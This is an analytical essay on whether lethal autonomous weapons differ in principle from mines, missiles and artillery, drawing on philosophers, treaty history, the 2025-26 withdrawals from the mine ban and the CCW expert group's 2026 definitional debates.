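Existing munitions also remove opportunities for mercy. Nobody can take pity on a person who is about to step on a mine. An artillery crew can refuse to fire, but they cannot see a frightened man in the trench and decide to spare him, and a missile's crew can usually do nothing after launch. An armed robot differs because it can take over jobs that a missile cannot do and in which a soldier could show mercy, such as searching houses or guarding a checkpoint.

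A stronger contrast with existing munitions is that robots could replace people who might refuse an order. A government that wants to fire on a crowd of its own citizens needs soldiers or police willing to do it, and sometimes they refuse. With enough robots, it would need only a few obedient technicians. Gubrud warns of "tyrants who rule through robot soldiers". A stock of torpedoes or anti-tank mines would not replace those soldiers or police. But remote-controlled robots would also reduce the number of people whose cooperation a tyrant needs, so autonomy worsens this danger but is not its only source.

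One reply is that a soldier who is free to spare a prisoner is also free to murder one, and that a machine lacks hatred as well as pity. How much mercy is worth may then depend on how often soldiers show it and how often they are cruel instead. Gubrud would not accept this as a full answer, because he thinks the decision to injure or kill is a burden that people must not hand over to machines, whether or not they fight wisely.

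Yet Gubrud makes exceptions himself. He thinks the case for automatic guns that shoot down incoming missiles is so strong that any treaty would have to allow them, provided that people supervise them and normally keep them switched off. He also sets these guns apart because they protect people from an immediate attack. Another of his examples is a homing missile that aborts its attack if it detects people near the target. Such a missile would in effect decide whether to kill, but it would probably be better than one that always explodes. If so, it cannot always be wrong to let a machine make that decision. A rule could still forbid machines to start an attack but allow them to call one off. Gubrud's example suggests this distinction but does not establish whether it is sound.

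### Is it a weapon or something like a soldier?

Much of this disagreement depends on what people compare the machine to. Sparrow speaks of robot warriors, and Heather Roff has described such systems as a class of combatants rather than simply weapons. Nathan Wood, in *The Problem with Killer Robots*, objects that this confuses two sets of rules. We judge soldiers by whether they can recognise a civilian, accept a surrender and answer for their crimes, and weapons by whether people can aim them at a military target and limit their effects. Wood argues that existing and near-future robots are weapons, and he quotes the roboticist Noel Sharkey's remark that they have more in common with a washing machine than with the Terminator.

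| Comparison | What fits | What doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| A weapon | People build it, activate it and can answer for its use | An ordinary weapon does not work out for itself which of many people to attack |
| A soldier | It may patrol, identify enemies and fire repeatedly | It has no conscience or legal duties, and nobody can punish it |
| A child soldier | It may act in ways its commander cannot control | A child can suffer, and using one in war wrongs the child |
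| A dog | Its handler answers for it although it picks whom to bite | A dog has instincts and feelings, and nobody can copy it a thousand times |

Legally, current machines seem best compared to weapons rather than combatants, since only people can carry out the duties that the law imposes. The moral objections remain, however. People can object to a poisoned well, which is not a combatant either, because of how it kills and whom it kills.

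Defenders of autonomous weapons sometimes call the robot a mere tool when someone asks who is responsible, then praise it for making better decisions than a soldier. Sparrow notes the tension between these claims. They can be reconciled, because a commander can sensibly compare the likely results of sending a patrol with those of sending a machine, whether the machine is a tool or a decision-maker. But he has to compare all the results, including what happens if somebody tries to surrender.

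Wood (2026) argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that the law governs how people use weapons and requires different things of different attackers. Infantry clearing a trench can see whether a man is unconscious, so they must not shoot him if he is. The pilot of a fast aircraft attacking the same trench usually cannot tell, so the law does not require him to. Wood infers that what we can demand of an autonomous weapon depends on its type, its sensors and its distance from the fighting. A missile that strikes once from far away needs much less ability to recognise the wounded than a robot that walks through the trench.

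This is a good reason not to condemn all autonomous weapons together. It also means that the robots most like soldiers would face the strictest requirements. Wood is optimistic that machines could meet them. The law protects people who clearly express an intention to surrender, so a machine would only have to recognise signs such as raised hands or a white flag, without guessing what anyone was thinking. He cites claims that some South Korean sentry systems can already do this. The ICRC doubts that the signs are so uniform. A badly wounded man may also be unable to make any sign, so the robot would have to recognise his condition or be kept away from places where such people are likely to be.

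### Could machines fight more lawfully than people?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who works on military robots, thinks it may be wrong not to use machines if they would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. A robot doesn't panic or seek revenge. It can combine information from many sensors quickly, and because it doesn't have to protect itself, it can move closer to a suspicious figure and wait to see whether he is holding a rifle or a metal tube. Arkin has proposed adding an "ethical governor", software that would block any attack the laws of war forbid.

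Wood cites a 2006 survey by the US Army's medical service of troops who had served in Iraq. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Some admitted harming a non-combatant unnecessarily (4% of soldiers and 7% of marines). Only 55% of soldiers and 40% of marines said they would report a member of their unit for injuring or killing an innocent person. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to behave unethically.

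The figures show that a machine would not need to be perfect to do better than some troops, but not that it would do better, because avoiding cruelty is only part of the task. Sparrow accepts that machines may become reliable, perhaps more so than people, at attacking submarines, aircraft or tanks in a limited area. He is much more doubtful about cities, where a machine would have to understand why somebody is carrying a gun.

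Sparrow also rejects judging machines by how human soldiers actually behave. An army that negligently kills two civilians for every ten enemy fighters cannot excuse itself by pointing out that others kill three. We can reasonably demand that soldiers never target civilians, even though some do. These examples show that human crimes don't lower the standard for machines, but not that a commander with two imperfect methods available should choose the one that will kill more civilians. Given the choice, civilians would presumably want the safer one. Sparrow replies, correctly, that people who must choose between two threats have not freely consented to either, but their preference is still a reason to choose the lesser threat.

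Asaro answers more effectively that a program that identifies civilians better than soldiers do could advise a person instead of replacing him. Remote control also keeps the operator out of danger, which removes much of the fear that leads soldiers to shoot too soon. So the fair comparison is often between an autonomous robot and the same robot with a well-informed operator. Arkin's case is strongest when an operator can't make the decision, for instance because the enemy has jammed the radio link or there is no time. Even then, a commander could sometimes choose not to attack.

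Wood draws the opposite conclusion from Arkin's claims. If a robot can aim better than any sniper, approach without fear and wait indefinitely, it will rarely need to kill anyone, because it could disable enemy soldiers instead. The law prohibits weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, and Wood argues that making such a robot lethal would break that rule. He doesn't object to autonomous weapons that don't kill. His 2026 defence of autonomous weapons is compatible with this argument because it concerns the duty to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones rather than the duty to avoid needless harm.

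Unlike most of the other arguments, this one clearly separates a very capable robot from a mine, a missile or a shell, none of which can choose to wound a man rather than kill him. But it depends on abilities that no present robot has, and on a demanding reading of the law, which generally allows soldiers to kill enemy combatants without first trying to disable them. It also would not protect civilians from a clumsy robot, because only a skilful one could choose to use less force.

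### Which weapons do the arguments rule out?

The table applies each argument to the three munitions and to a robot that patrols and shoots people. Where an argument has two plausible versions, the table lists them separately.

| Argument | Land mine | Missile that picks one ship of several | Shell at an unseen position | Robot that decides to fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody must be responsible | Sparrow says yes for anti-personnel mines, but his reasoning is doubtful | No | No | Only if it has ends of its own |
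| Somebody must consider each victim | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Somebody must decide on each attack | Yes | No, if the crew chose the group | No | Yes |
| The public sees the method as contemptuous | Perhaps | Probably not | Probably not | Yes, if the revulsion is firm |
| The weapon itself must have the right reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The user's reasons must cover each strike | Usually | No, if any of the ships would do | No | Usually, when it operates among people |
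| Somebody must be able to show mercy | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes, and it replaces people who could |
| A weapon must not kill if it could disable | No | No | No | Only a very capable one |

Three of the arguments can distinguish robots from all three munitions. Sparrow's argument about responsibility applies to machines with goals of their own, and Wood's argument about needless killing applies to machines of extraordinary skill. Neither kind of machine exists. The appeal to public revulsion could apply to today's robots, but only as long as the public sees them differently from mines.

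Asaro's demand for a human decision on each attack, probably the best argument against present robots, also rules out mines, as does the requirement that the user's reasons cover each strike. People who hold these views can consistently accept most homing missiles and nearly all artillery, but they have to condemn mines that kill people or explain what excuses them. The stricter versions, which require either that somebody consider each victim or that the weapon itself have reasons, would forbid so much ordinary warfare that they are close to pacifism.

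The loss of mercy is an objection to mines and robots alike, and to a lesser extent to every weapon that kills at a distance. The particular concern with robots is that they could replace large numbers of people who might have refused to fire. Simpson and Müller's standard, by contrast, does not rule out robots or munitions as a class. It would allow a robot that put civilians at the lowest achievable risk and forbid a mine that did not.

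## If the line is only a convention, is it still worth keeping?

If no principle separates armed robots from all the munitions that people accept, the taboo is a convention, like the rule that cars keep to one side of the road. Conventions can be well worth keeping. Drivers avoid collisions by following the same rule, even though neither side of the road is better. Enemies in a war have much less reason to cooperate than drivers do, so a convention that limits weapons works only if each side can tell when the other has broken it and both gain enough by keeping it.

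### Why simple limits are easier to agree on

The American economist Thomas Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, used games to explain how an arbitrary clue can be valuable. Two players who cannot talk to each other must each pick one of two options. If they pick the same one, each gets $10, and otherwise neither gets anything. With nothing to tell the options apart, they match half the time, so each gets $5 on average. If somebody underlines one of the options, both players can pick that one and get $10 each. The underlining is worth $5 to each player, although it doesn't make the option any better.

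A clue may also favour one player. Schelling thinks a rational player will accept the smaller prize if the clue points to it, because without a clue both players may end up with nothing.

Enemies are in a similar position if both would prefer a limited war but cannot negotiate the limits. In a passage in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, Schelling lists rules that armies might have adopted for poison gas, such as using it only against soldiers, only in defence or only after a warning. Some might have made sense, but each side would have had to guess which one the other had in mind. "No gas" was the obvious choice. He makes the same point about nuclear weapons: "Ten nuclears? Why not eleven or twenty or a hundred?" A limit of zero is also easier to check, because a single use breaks it.

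In his 2005 Nobel lecture, reproduced in *Thomas Schelling's Nobel prize speech*, Schelling treated the special status of nuclear weapons as an established convention that covers even a small nuclear bomb. He did not think this status depended on how destructive each weapon is. He considered the tradition of not using nuclear weapons as important to preserve as the treaty against their spread.

The strategist Bernard Brodie, in *Escalation and the Nuclear Option*, objected to treating the line between nuclear and conventional weapons as one that must never be crossed. He thought that using a nuclear weapon on the battlefield was at least as likely to prevent escalation as to cause it, depending on what the enemy hoped for and feared. He also noted that supporters of a fixed line wanted a large and costly build-up of conventional forces. Brodie was right that a fixed line can forbid the better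 choice in a particular case. But a government that crosses the line based on its judgment of the enemy's intentions must also hope that the enemy judges the government's intentions correctly.

The equivalent of "no gas" for autonomous weapons would be "no machine decides to fire". That rule is simple, but mines, Phalanx and the Harpy broke it decades ago, and navies are very unlikely to give up the guns that protect their ships from missiles. The ICRC's limits on duration, area and type of target fit existing practice better, but they resemble the rules about gas that Schelling thought enemies would struggle to agree on. One side might take a "short time" to mean ten minutes and the other a day. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people is more promising as a convention, because it is nearly as simple as "no gas" and, apart from anti-personnel mines, few weapons in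 use would clearly violate it.

### How a weapon becomes taboo

Schelling's games explain why people settle on a particular line, but not why they come to feel that crossing it is shameful. The political scientist Richard Price studied how this happened with chemical weapons. In 1899 governments agreed not to use shells made only to spread poisonous gas, before such shells had been used in a major war. Armies used gas on a huge scale in the First World War anyway, and in 1925 governments banned its use again. During the Second World War the armies fighting in Europe had large stocks of gas but did not use them against each other on the battlefield.

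Price argued that the cruelty of gas could not fully explain the taboo, since fire and shrapnel also cause terrible suffering. Treaties had already treated gas as a separate kind of weapon, and its opponents had come to describe it as uncivilised. Fear of retaliation must also have discouraged its use. But a state with no such fear still had to consider how using gas would make it look, and states accused of using gas have usually denied it.

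Nina Tannenwald, who studied the nuclear taboo, pointed out that the United States did not use nuclear weapons even against enemies that had none, such as North Vietnam. Fear of direct retaliation cannot easily explain that restraint. In her account, protest movements and non-nuclear governments helped make the weapons unacceptable, and each war fought without them strengthened the expectation that nobody would use them. Powerful governments also helped. CSBA's *Nuclear-Conventional Firebreaks* (2013) reports that American administrations since 1961 have tried to rely less on nuclear weapons and to make the taboo permanent.

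Autonomous weapons already carry some stigma of this kind. After the UN report on Libya, the head of the company that makes the Kargu-2 denied any autonomous attack, and a Pentagon official has claimed that a human was always in the loop, although American policy doesn't require one. These statements suggest that both saw the accusation as damaging. However, governments can deny using a weapon and still continue to develop it.

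### How principled are the lines in existing treaties?

Governments have drawn several lines between weapons by treaty, and each left out weapons that seem to raise the same objection.

| Treaty | What it forbids | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration on expanding bullets, 1899 | Bullets that expand or flatten easily in the body | Explosive shells, which can cause worse wounds |
| Protocol on blinding lasers, 1995 | Laser weapons designed to blind people permanently | Lasers that guide bombs or destroy sensors, even if they blind someone by accident |
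| Ban on anti-personnel mines, 1997 | Mines that a person's presence or touch sets off | Anti-vehicle mines, and charges that a soldier detonates by switch |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008 | Most weapons that scatter small explosive charges | Weapons with a few larger charges, each of which finds a single target |

The 1899 declaration rested on the clear principle that soldiers should not cause more suffering than they need to put an enemy out of action. But it bound its parties only in wars with one another, so it did not protect people fighting colonial armies. Police forces still use expanding bullets, partly because these bullets are less likely to pass through a suspect and hit somebody behind him.

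Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, describe how governments came to ban blinding lasers. The International Committee of the Red Cross held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991, at which doctors and lawyers explained what sudden, incurable blindness does to a person. Some replied that blinding is better than killing. France and Germany wanted to prohibit blinding as a method of warfare, whereas Britain and the United States wanted to prohibit only weapons designed to blind. The narrower version won in a closed meeting. A soldier may therefore lawfully kill an enemy but not use a laser designed to blind him for life, and whether a laser is banned depends on what it was designed to do as well as the injury it causes.

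Governments first tried a finely graded rule for mines. At a CCW conference in the mid-1990s, they distinguished anti-personnel mines from anti-tank mines, and "dumb" mines from "smart" ones that switch themselves off. Campaigners and sympathetic governments thought this far too weak. In 1997 they banned all anti-personnel mines, including smart ones that would probably have harmed fewer civilians than dumb ones. They gave up some precision for a rule everyone could understand, much as Schelling would have predicted.

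They left out anti-vehicle mines, though a bus can set one off. Bolton and colleagues, who object to all killing by machine, would draw the line "across the board", from anti-vehicle mines to the most complex robot.

The mine ban nevertheless contains something close to a rule about who decides. A Claymore is a charge that sprays steel balls in one direction. If a soldier watches the path and presses a switch, the treaty permits it. If the soldier attaches a tripwire and leaves, the same charge becomes a banned mine. Governments have therefore accepted a line that depends on whether a person or a mechanism sets off the weapon. They accepted it because mines maim civilians, not because they thought being killed by a tripwire violates the victim's dignity, but both reasons support the same rule in practice.

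### The machine selection that states accepted in 2008

Older cluster bombs scatter dozens or hundreds of bomblets over a wide area. Many fail to explode on landing and can go off later when a farmer or child touches them, which is why campaigners said they were effectively landmines. The mine-clearing charity MAG describes the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions as inspired by the mine ban.

The convention exempts a weapon with fewer than ten explosive submunitions if each one weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to detect and engage a single target, and has both an electronic self-destruct mechanism and an electronic feature that deactivates it. The exemption covers some artillery shells that release two sensor-fused submunitions over a group of tanks, but not the American CBU-105, because it carries forty.

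In 2008, more than 100 governments adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which prohibited bomblets that cannot select a target but allowed submunitions whose sensors find a particular vehicle to hit. The governments expected the second kind to kill fewer civilians and leave fewer unexploded charges. Their decision is hard to reconcile with the belief that a machine must never take part in choosing a target. It fits much better with the belief that sensors may choose among vehicles for a few seconds, over a small area that a person has picked, though the governments were not agreeing to robots that patrol a town.

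The exemption makes the convention harder to apply. A government must now count, weigh and test a munition before it can say whether the convention covers it, whereas it can recognise poison gas without weighing it.

### Why autonomous weapons don't fit the old campaigns

Rosert and Sauer compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with the earlier ones against blinding lasers and mines, and concluded that it had copied too much from them. Mines produce a recognisable injury, and photographs of people who had lost legs persuaded governments and the public. Blindness was also easy to imagine. Autonomous weapons cause no distinctive injury, since a bullet does the same damage whether a person or a program fired it. They may also look just like remote-controlled weapons from the outside.

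The earlier campaigns could also name the object they wanted to ban. Autonomy, by contrast, is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, and the same weapon may be autonomous at one time and under an operator's control at another. This makes it hard to stigmatize a particular weapon. The phrase "killer robots" attracts attention, but Rosert and Sauer think it makes the weapons sound like science fiction and therefore less urgent. Blinding lasers had the same problem in the 1970s, when diplomats discussed them as future weapons.

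In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Rosert and Sauer are most critical of the argument that autonomous weapons cannot distinguish civilians from combatants. The same argument worked against mines, but they point out that it implies autonomous weapons become acceptable once they can make that distinction. They recommend arguing from human dignity instead, and asking governments to require human control over all weapons rather than to ban one category.

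The second recommendation deals well with the problem of naming the object, since a duty of human control would apply to a drone, a tank or a program on a laptop. But it is less simple than "no gas", because governments would still have to agree on how much control is enough. The advice about dignity is riskier. Rosert and Sauer expect an appeal to dignity to provoke a stronger public reaction, but most Americans surveyed thought an autonomous drone no worse for the victim's dignity than a remote-controlled one. Campaigners might do better with the plainer claim that a human should make the decision, which survey respondents in nine countries strongly endorsed.

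When Rosert and Sauer wrote, 30 states supported a ban, but the campaign also lacked an influential state to lead it the way Canada had led the effort against mines. According to World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots'*, the campaigners against mines and cluster munitions each left the CCW after one failed attempt, whereas those against autonomous weapons stayed for ten years. Rosert and Sauer advised the campaigners against autonomous weapons to stay and press for majority voting, which both researchers believe the convention allows. In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer still thinks a binding duty to keep meaningful human control is both feasible and necessary.

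### What automatic air defences have made normal

Armed forces also create norms by what they do. Ingvild Bode and her colleagues argue that militaries have already lowered the accepted standard of human control in this way. For decades, armies and navies have used air defences that work faster than their operators can follow, and the operators often have little idea how the computer reached its conclusion. As more countries bought these systems, such limited supervision came to seem normal before anyone tried to write a standard of human control into a treaty.

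The Patriot accidents fit this account, since the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The Pentagon's decision to exempt many supervised defences from its senior review fits it too. Familiarity may also help explain why people in nine countries gave middling ratings to a "defence system" that fires by itself.

It is harder to show that accepting Phalanx leads anyone to accept a robot that shoots people. Navies have mostly used automatic guns against missiles and aircraft, close to their own ships, with a crew beside the switch. That practice could just as well have established a norm that machines may fire only at incoming objects. The buyers of sentry guns who asked for a human command before firing seem to have held a similar norm. Bode's argument is therefore a good reason to write down which parts of existing practice governments accept, because if they approve whatever armies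 already do, an operator who has half a second to object will count as being in control.

### Does the line protect cruder weapons?

Palmer Luckey complains, in the case of mines, that if a treaty bans smart weapons but permits dumb ones, soldiers will use the dumb ones. Lawyers and engineers have made the same argument. *Beyond the Ban* (Loke, 2018), a Cambridge undergraduate dissertation, cites Charles Dunlap's warning that a ban based on today's technology could prevent improvements that would later save lives. Guided bombs, for example, replaced the kind of mass bombing of cities seen in the Second World War. Ronald Arkin compares banning autonomous weapons to Luddism.

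Loke also gives the campaigners' reply that even if machines eventually obey the law better than soldiers, their judgement may be poor at first, and armies have an incentive to test them in wars where the mistakes will kill foreign civilians. This is a serious worry, but it supports a moratorium or strict testing better than a permanent ban.

The complaint is strongest when an army would otherwise use a cruder weapon. An army that cannot send an autonomous drone to find a rocket launcher in a wood might shell the whole wood instead. But it might send a drone with an operator, in which case the ban does much less harm. Negotiators can write exceptions for weapons that would spare civilians, as they did in 2008, though each exception makes the line harder to recognise.

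### Can anyone tell when an enemy has crossed it?

Schelling's limits depend on each side noticing when the other breaks them. Loke rates five kinds of weapon by how hard it is to establish that someone has used them. The difficulty is rated low for nuclear weapons, chemical and biological weapons, mines and blinding lasers, and moderate for autonomous weapons. These ratings are one student's judgements, not measurements, and "moderate" seems too low. After a Harop destroyed a bus in Nagorno-Karabakh, outsiders could not tell from the wreckage whether an operator had approved the strike.

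The main obstacle to verifying a ban is that software that lets a robot decide to fire may leave no trace that an enemy can find, and its owner can erase it before an inspection. Dual use is a lesser obstacle. Factories use many of the same chemicals as makers of poison gas, but gas leaves traces in soil and blood. Governments could require weapons to record who approved each attack. Such records would help a country police its own forces, but few armies would hand them to an enemy in the middle of a war.

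Battlefield evidence could still help show whether a robot is choosing its own targets. If soldiers jam its radio link and it keeps picking new targets for an hour, a person probably isn't choosing them. This test would not work on a robot that operators control through a cable, and a drone that is only finishing an attack its operator started would look much the same for the last few seconds.

A line that people can see would be easier to check. The robot makers' pledge has this advantage because it covers remote-controlled robots too, so anyone who sees a gun on a robot can tell that somebody has armed it. A treaty that drew the same line would also forbid the remote-controlled robots that Ukraine uses in place of infantry. The rule for Claymore mines suggests a compromise. A photograph of a stockpile doesn't show whether soldiers will use switches or tripwires, but governments still thought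 the rule against tripwires was worth having, because most of them wanted their own armies to follow it and wreckage or witnesses would sometimes expose those that didn't.

### The withdrawals from the mine ban

Any convention about weapons may collapse when a country feels threatened. The ban on anti-personnel mines recently faced this test. The treaty's text is very simple, and its members promise "never under any circumstances" to use the weapon. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all. For years, even most of the big countries that never joined largely avoided using mines.

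In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states jointly recommended leaving the landmine treaty (Counter-IED Report, *Poland and Baltic states want to exit landmine treaty*). Finland announced the same intention on 1 April. All five governments submitted their withdrawals, on dates listed in Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025), and each withdrawal took effect six months later.

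| Country | Joined | Gave notice | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

No country had left before. All five border Russia, which never joined and has laid vast numbers of mines across Ukraine. They argued that it was too dangerous to give up a weapon their likely enemy would use. In UNN's *Poland officially withdraws from the Ottawa Convention*, the Polish politician Joanna Kluzik-Rostkowska claimed that Ukraine had slowed the invasion with almost three million anti-personnel mines. She said that there would be mines on Polish soil in any conflict, and that the only question was whether they would all be Russian.

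Adam Ploszka of Amnesty International replied that nobody had produced data showing that the mines had stopped Russian troops. Portal Obronny's *Miny przeciwpiechotne zabijają coraz więcej osób. Polska wycofała się z kluczowego traktatu* adds that military experts credit a series of barriers instead. This reverses a debate from the 1990s, when studies that played down the military value of mines helped win support for the ban. If a taboo survives partly because generals think the weapon is of little use, it is in danger as soon as they change their minds. A taboo against autonomous weapons would start at a disadvantage, because many generals already want them.

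Ukraine could not leave the treaty, because a country's withdrawal does not take effect while it is at war. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty until the war ended, which the treaty does not allow. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Ukraine has since made and used anti-personnel mines, including some that are 3D-printed and some dropped by drones. Poland plans to buy almost 15 million mines, more than a quarter of the number that all the treaty's members have destroyed. Finland intends to start making a million in 2028.

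Public pressure did not stop these governments from leaving the treaty. At least 22 member states, the UN secretary-general and more than 100 Nobel laureates expressed concern about the withdrawals, and 80,000 Europeans signed a petition against them. The case against anti-personnel mines is about as strong as a case against a weapon can be, but that did not stop them either. In 2025 mines and leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people, and 84% of those whose status was recorded were civilians. The increase in casualties came mainly from Myanmar and Syria, which never joined the treaty, so it is little evidence of the withdrawals' effect.

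The treaty has not collapsed, however. It still has 162 members, and Lebanon joined during a conflict. The five that left did so openly and gave the required notice, as a government does if it still takes the rule seriously. Most of the mines that members destroyed are gone for good, and most of the land they cleared is safe to farm.

The withdrawals are also an imperfect test of Schelling's theory, which concerns limits that both sides keep because each expects the other to. The mine ban required Russia's neighbours to give up mines whether or not Russia did. A ban on autonomous weapons without Russia, China and the United States would put its members in the same position, and they could abandon it much faster. Finland needs factories and several years to replace its mines, whereas an army with remote-controlled robots might need only a software update.

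## Where have states and companies drawn the boundary?

After twelve years of talks, states have agreed on a rough description of autonomous weapons but no binding rule. The description depends mainly on whether a person chose the target, so it excludes most homing missiles but includes the Harpy. Companies that supply AI models to armed forces have had to take a position sooner, because the Pentagon wanted contract terms. Anthropic ended up in court over the terms it refused.

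### What four governments mean by "autonomous"

The CCW talks started as informal meetings in 2014 and passed to a formal group of government experts in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). For years the members couldn't agree on what counted as an autonomous weapon. The Congressional Research Service (2020) reported that Britain and some others took the term to mean machines capable of human-level cognition, while a few governments saw no need for a definition. *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?*, a survey of the definitions, traces the most common one to the Pentagon's 2012 directive, which defines these weapons by what they do.

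British military doctrine in 2017 counted a system as autonomous only if it was "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Russia described autonomous weapons to the expert group as uncrewed equipment, "other than ordnance", that carries out missions without any operator involvement. China's 2018 position paper listed five features: the weapon is lethal, no human controls it at any point in its task, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills regardless of circumstances and targets, and it learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations.

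| Definition | Anti-vehicle mine | Missile fired at a tank the crew has seen | Harpy | Robot with fixed software that patrols and shoots people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States: can "select and engage targets without further intervention" | Exempt by name | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Russia: uncrewed equipment "other than ordnance" | Let through | Let through | Probably let through | Autonomous, if no operator takes part |
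| Britain, 2017: understands "higher-level intent" | Let through | Let through | Let through | Let through |
| China, 2018: all five features | Let through | Let through | Let through | Let through |

Russia's wording comes closest to the popular feeling that a missile is acceptable and a robot with a gun is not, because it exempts munitions as a category. But it would probably also exempt a small drone that searches for soldiers and blows itself up beside them, while covering a reusable robot that finds and shoots the same soldiers, though the soldiers seem to gain nothing from that difference.

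China's list is narrower than it looks, because a weapon must have all five features to be covered. An anti-personnel mine has four and is excluded only because it cannot learn. A robot that learned constantly would also be excluded if it had an off switch. A government could support a ban on weapons with all five features without giving up any weapon it has or is likely to want. In 2020 the Congressional Research Service put China in a category of its own, neither for nor against a ban.

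In *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a statement to the expert group, American diplomats asked whether people were worried about a type of weapon or about how armies use it, since the same missile may be semi-autonomous in one attack and autonomous in another. The experts eventually adopted much the same view.

### The definition the experts agreed on

In November 2024 the group provisionally agreed to describe an autonomous weapon as one whose components enable it to "identify and/or select, and engage" a target. By June 2026 the chair's draft required all three functions. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) quotes the draft as covering any weapon whose parts together "can identify, select, and engage a target" without action by its human operator.

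The extra requirement may matter for old weapons. In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch worried that the word "identify" could narrow the scope. A pressure fuse doesn't identify anything in the ordinary sense, so a government that wants to keep mines out of the definition could rely on that word. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text* (2025), also left open "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems". But under that draft, a weapon is not excluded just because a person set its target parameters beforehand, so a patrolling robot could not be excluded on the grounds that it merely carries out its commander's choice.

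The talks have always concerned "lethal" autonomous weapons, which might seem to exclude a gun that shoots down missiles. The December draft closed most of that gap by keeping a weapon within the definition even if it can also be used just to injure people or destroy objects. Human Rights Watch wanted to delete "lethal".

On 1 September 2026, delegates reopened the question of where to draw the boundary, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had proposed a text in which the weapon engages its target "with lethal force". Israel and Greece welcomed the phrase. Belgium feared it would exclude cyber weapons and weapons not meant to kill, and Denmark pointed out that the law of war has no test of lethality. Switzerland suggested "with force" as a compromise.

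Three days later the chair read out how the group understood the definition. It covers a system based on what the system "is capable of", whatever its designers built it to do. The group had considered proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function but did not adopt them. The word "lethal" therefore excludes very little. Phalanx in its automatic mode seems to meet the definition, although navies bought it to shoot at missiles.

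The experts exclude ordinary homing missiles on different grounds. A weapon falls outside their definition when the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined the specific target or "specific group of targets". The chair gave the example of a particular formation that the attackers had identified themselves. If they have only named a class of targets and the machine determines which members to attack, the definition still covers the weapon. The Pentagon makes nearly the same distinction and also refers to specific groups of targets.

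Norway tried to define what counts as a group. Its delegate thought that "that convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road" would qualify, because the tanks are together in one place at one time. Enemy combatants A, B and C, in different parts of the battlefield, would not, even if the operator had picked out each of them. So on Norway's reading, a drone that searched a city for three men using their photographs would be an autonomous weapon. Israel argued that people have already made the critical judgement once they have determined the specific target or targets, and on that view the drone might well not count as an autonomous weapon.

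The chair's explanation doesn't clearly settle the case, because people chose the three men but the men are not a formation. For someone who objects to machines choosing whom to kill, this drone should be less troubling than one that shoots anyone carrying a rifle, because a person chose its targets. There is still good reason to object if the worry is whether people can foresee whom the drone will harm, since it may attack the wrong man, or the right one in a crowded market.

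The chair had also suggested that a weapon should fall outside the definition only if people determine the moment of engagement as well as the target. China replied that weapons set off by something other than their user have existed since the First World War. Their users cannot know beforehand exactly when they will engage, so the addition would class a large number of "non-autonomous weapons" as autonomous. This is the continuity argument used to defend old munitions, but China gave no reason for assuming that those munitions were not autonomous. Singapore objected on more practical grounds that a state can anticipate the circumstances of an attack but never fully determine them, because weather changes and enemies move.

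### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

Navies can accept a definition that covers Phalanx because the definition doesn't ban the weapons it covers. The talks have increasingly followed what diplomats call a two-tier approach, under which states would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. The experts' 2023 report already included both tiers, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Under that report, states must not deploy a system that cannot comply with international law, and should limit the targets, duration and scope of the rest.

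The first tier of the December draft forbade three things:

1. using autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or cannot comply with humanitarian law for some other reason;
2. using them if people cannot anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires;
3. using them to attack civilians or civilian objects.

Under the second tier, states were asked to limit the types of target, the time, the area and the number of attacks. They were also asked to ensure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time or that it can disable itself, and that it cannot significantly change its own mission by learning while in use.

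Human Rights Watch complained, with some justification, that the prohibitions largely repeated existing law, which already forbids attacking civilians with any weapon. The draft would have allowed the Harpy over open sea, and also a robot that shot at people, provided its users could anticipate and limit the effects. The second prohibition is still useful because it applies a general rule of war to machines that search for targets, but it doesn't treat a machine's choice of whom to kill as wrong in itself.

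In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC proposed a ban on targeting people that would cover any autonomous weapon designed or used "to be triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines defines those mines in almost the same terms, so the ICRC was in effect asking states to extend to autonomous weapons a limit that most of them had already accepted for mines.

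The same paper proposed that the experts restore a rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, which had been dropped from the July draft. The experts do not seem to have adopted the ban on targeting people, since the ICRC was still calling for it in November.

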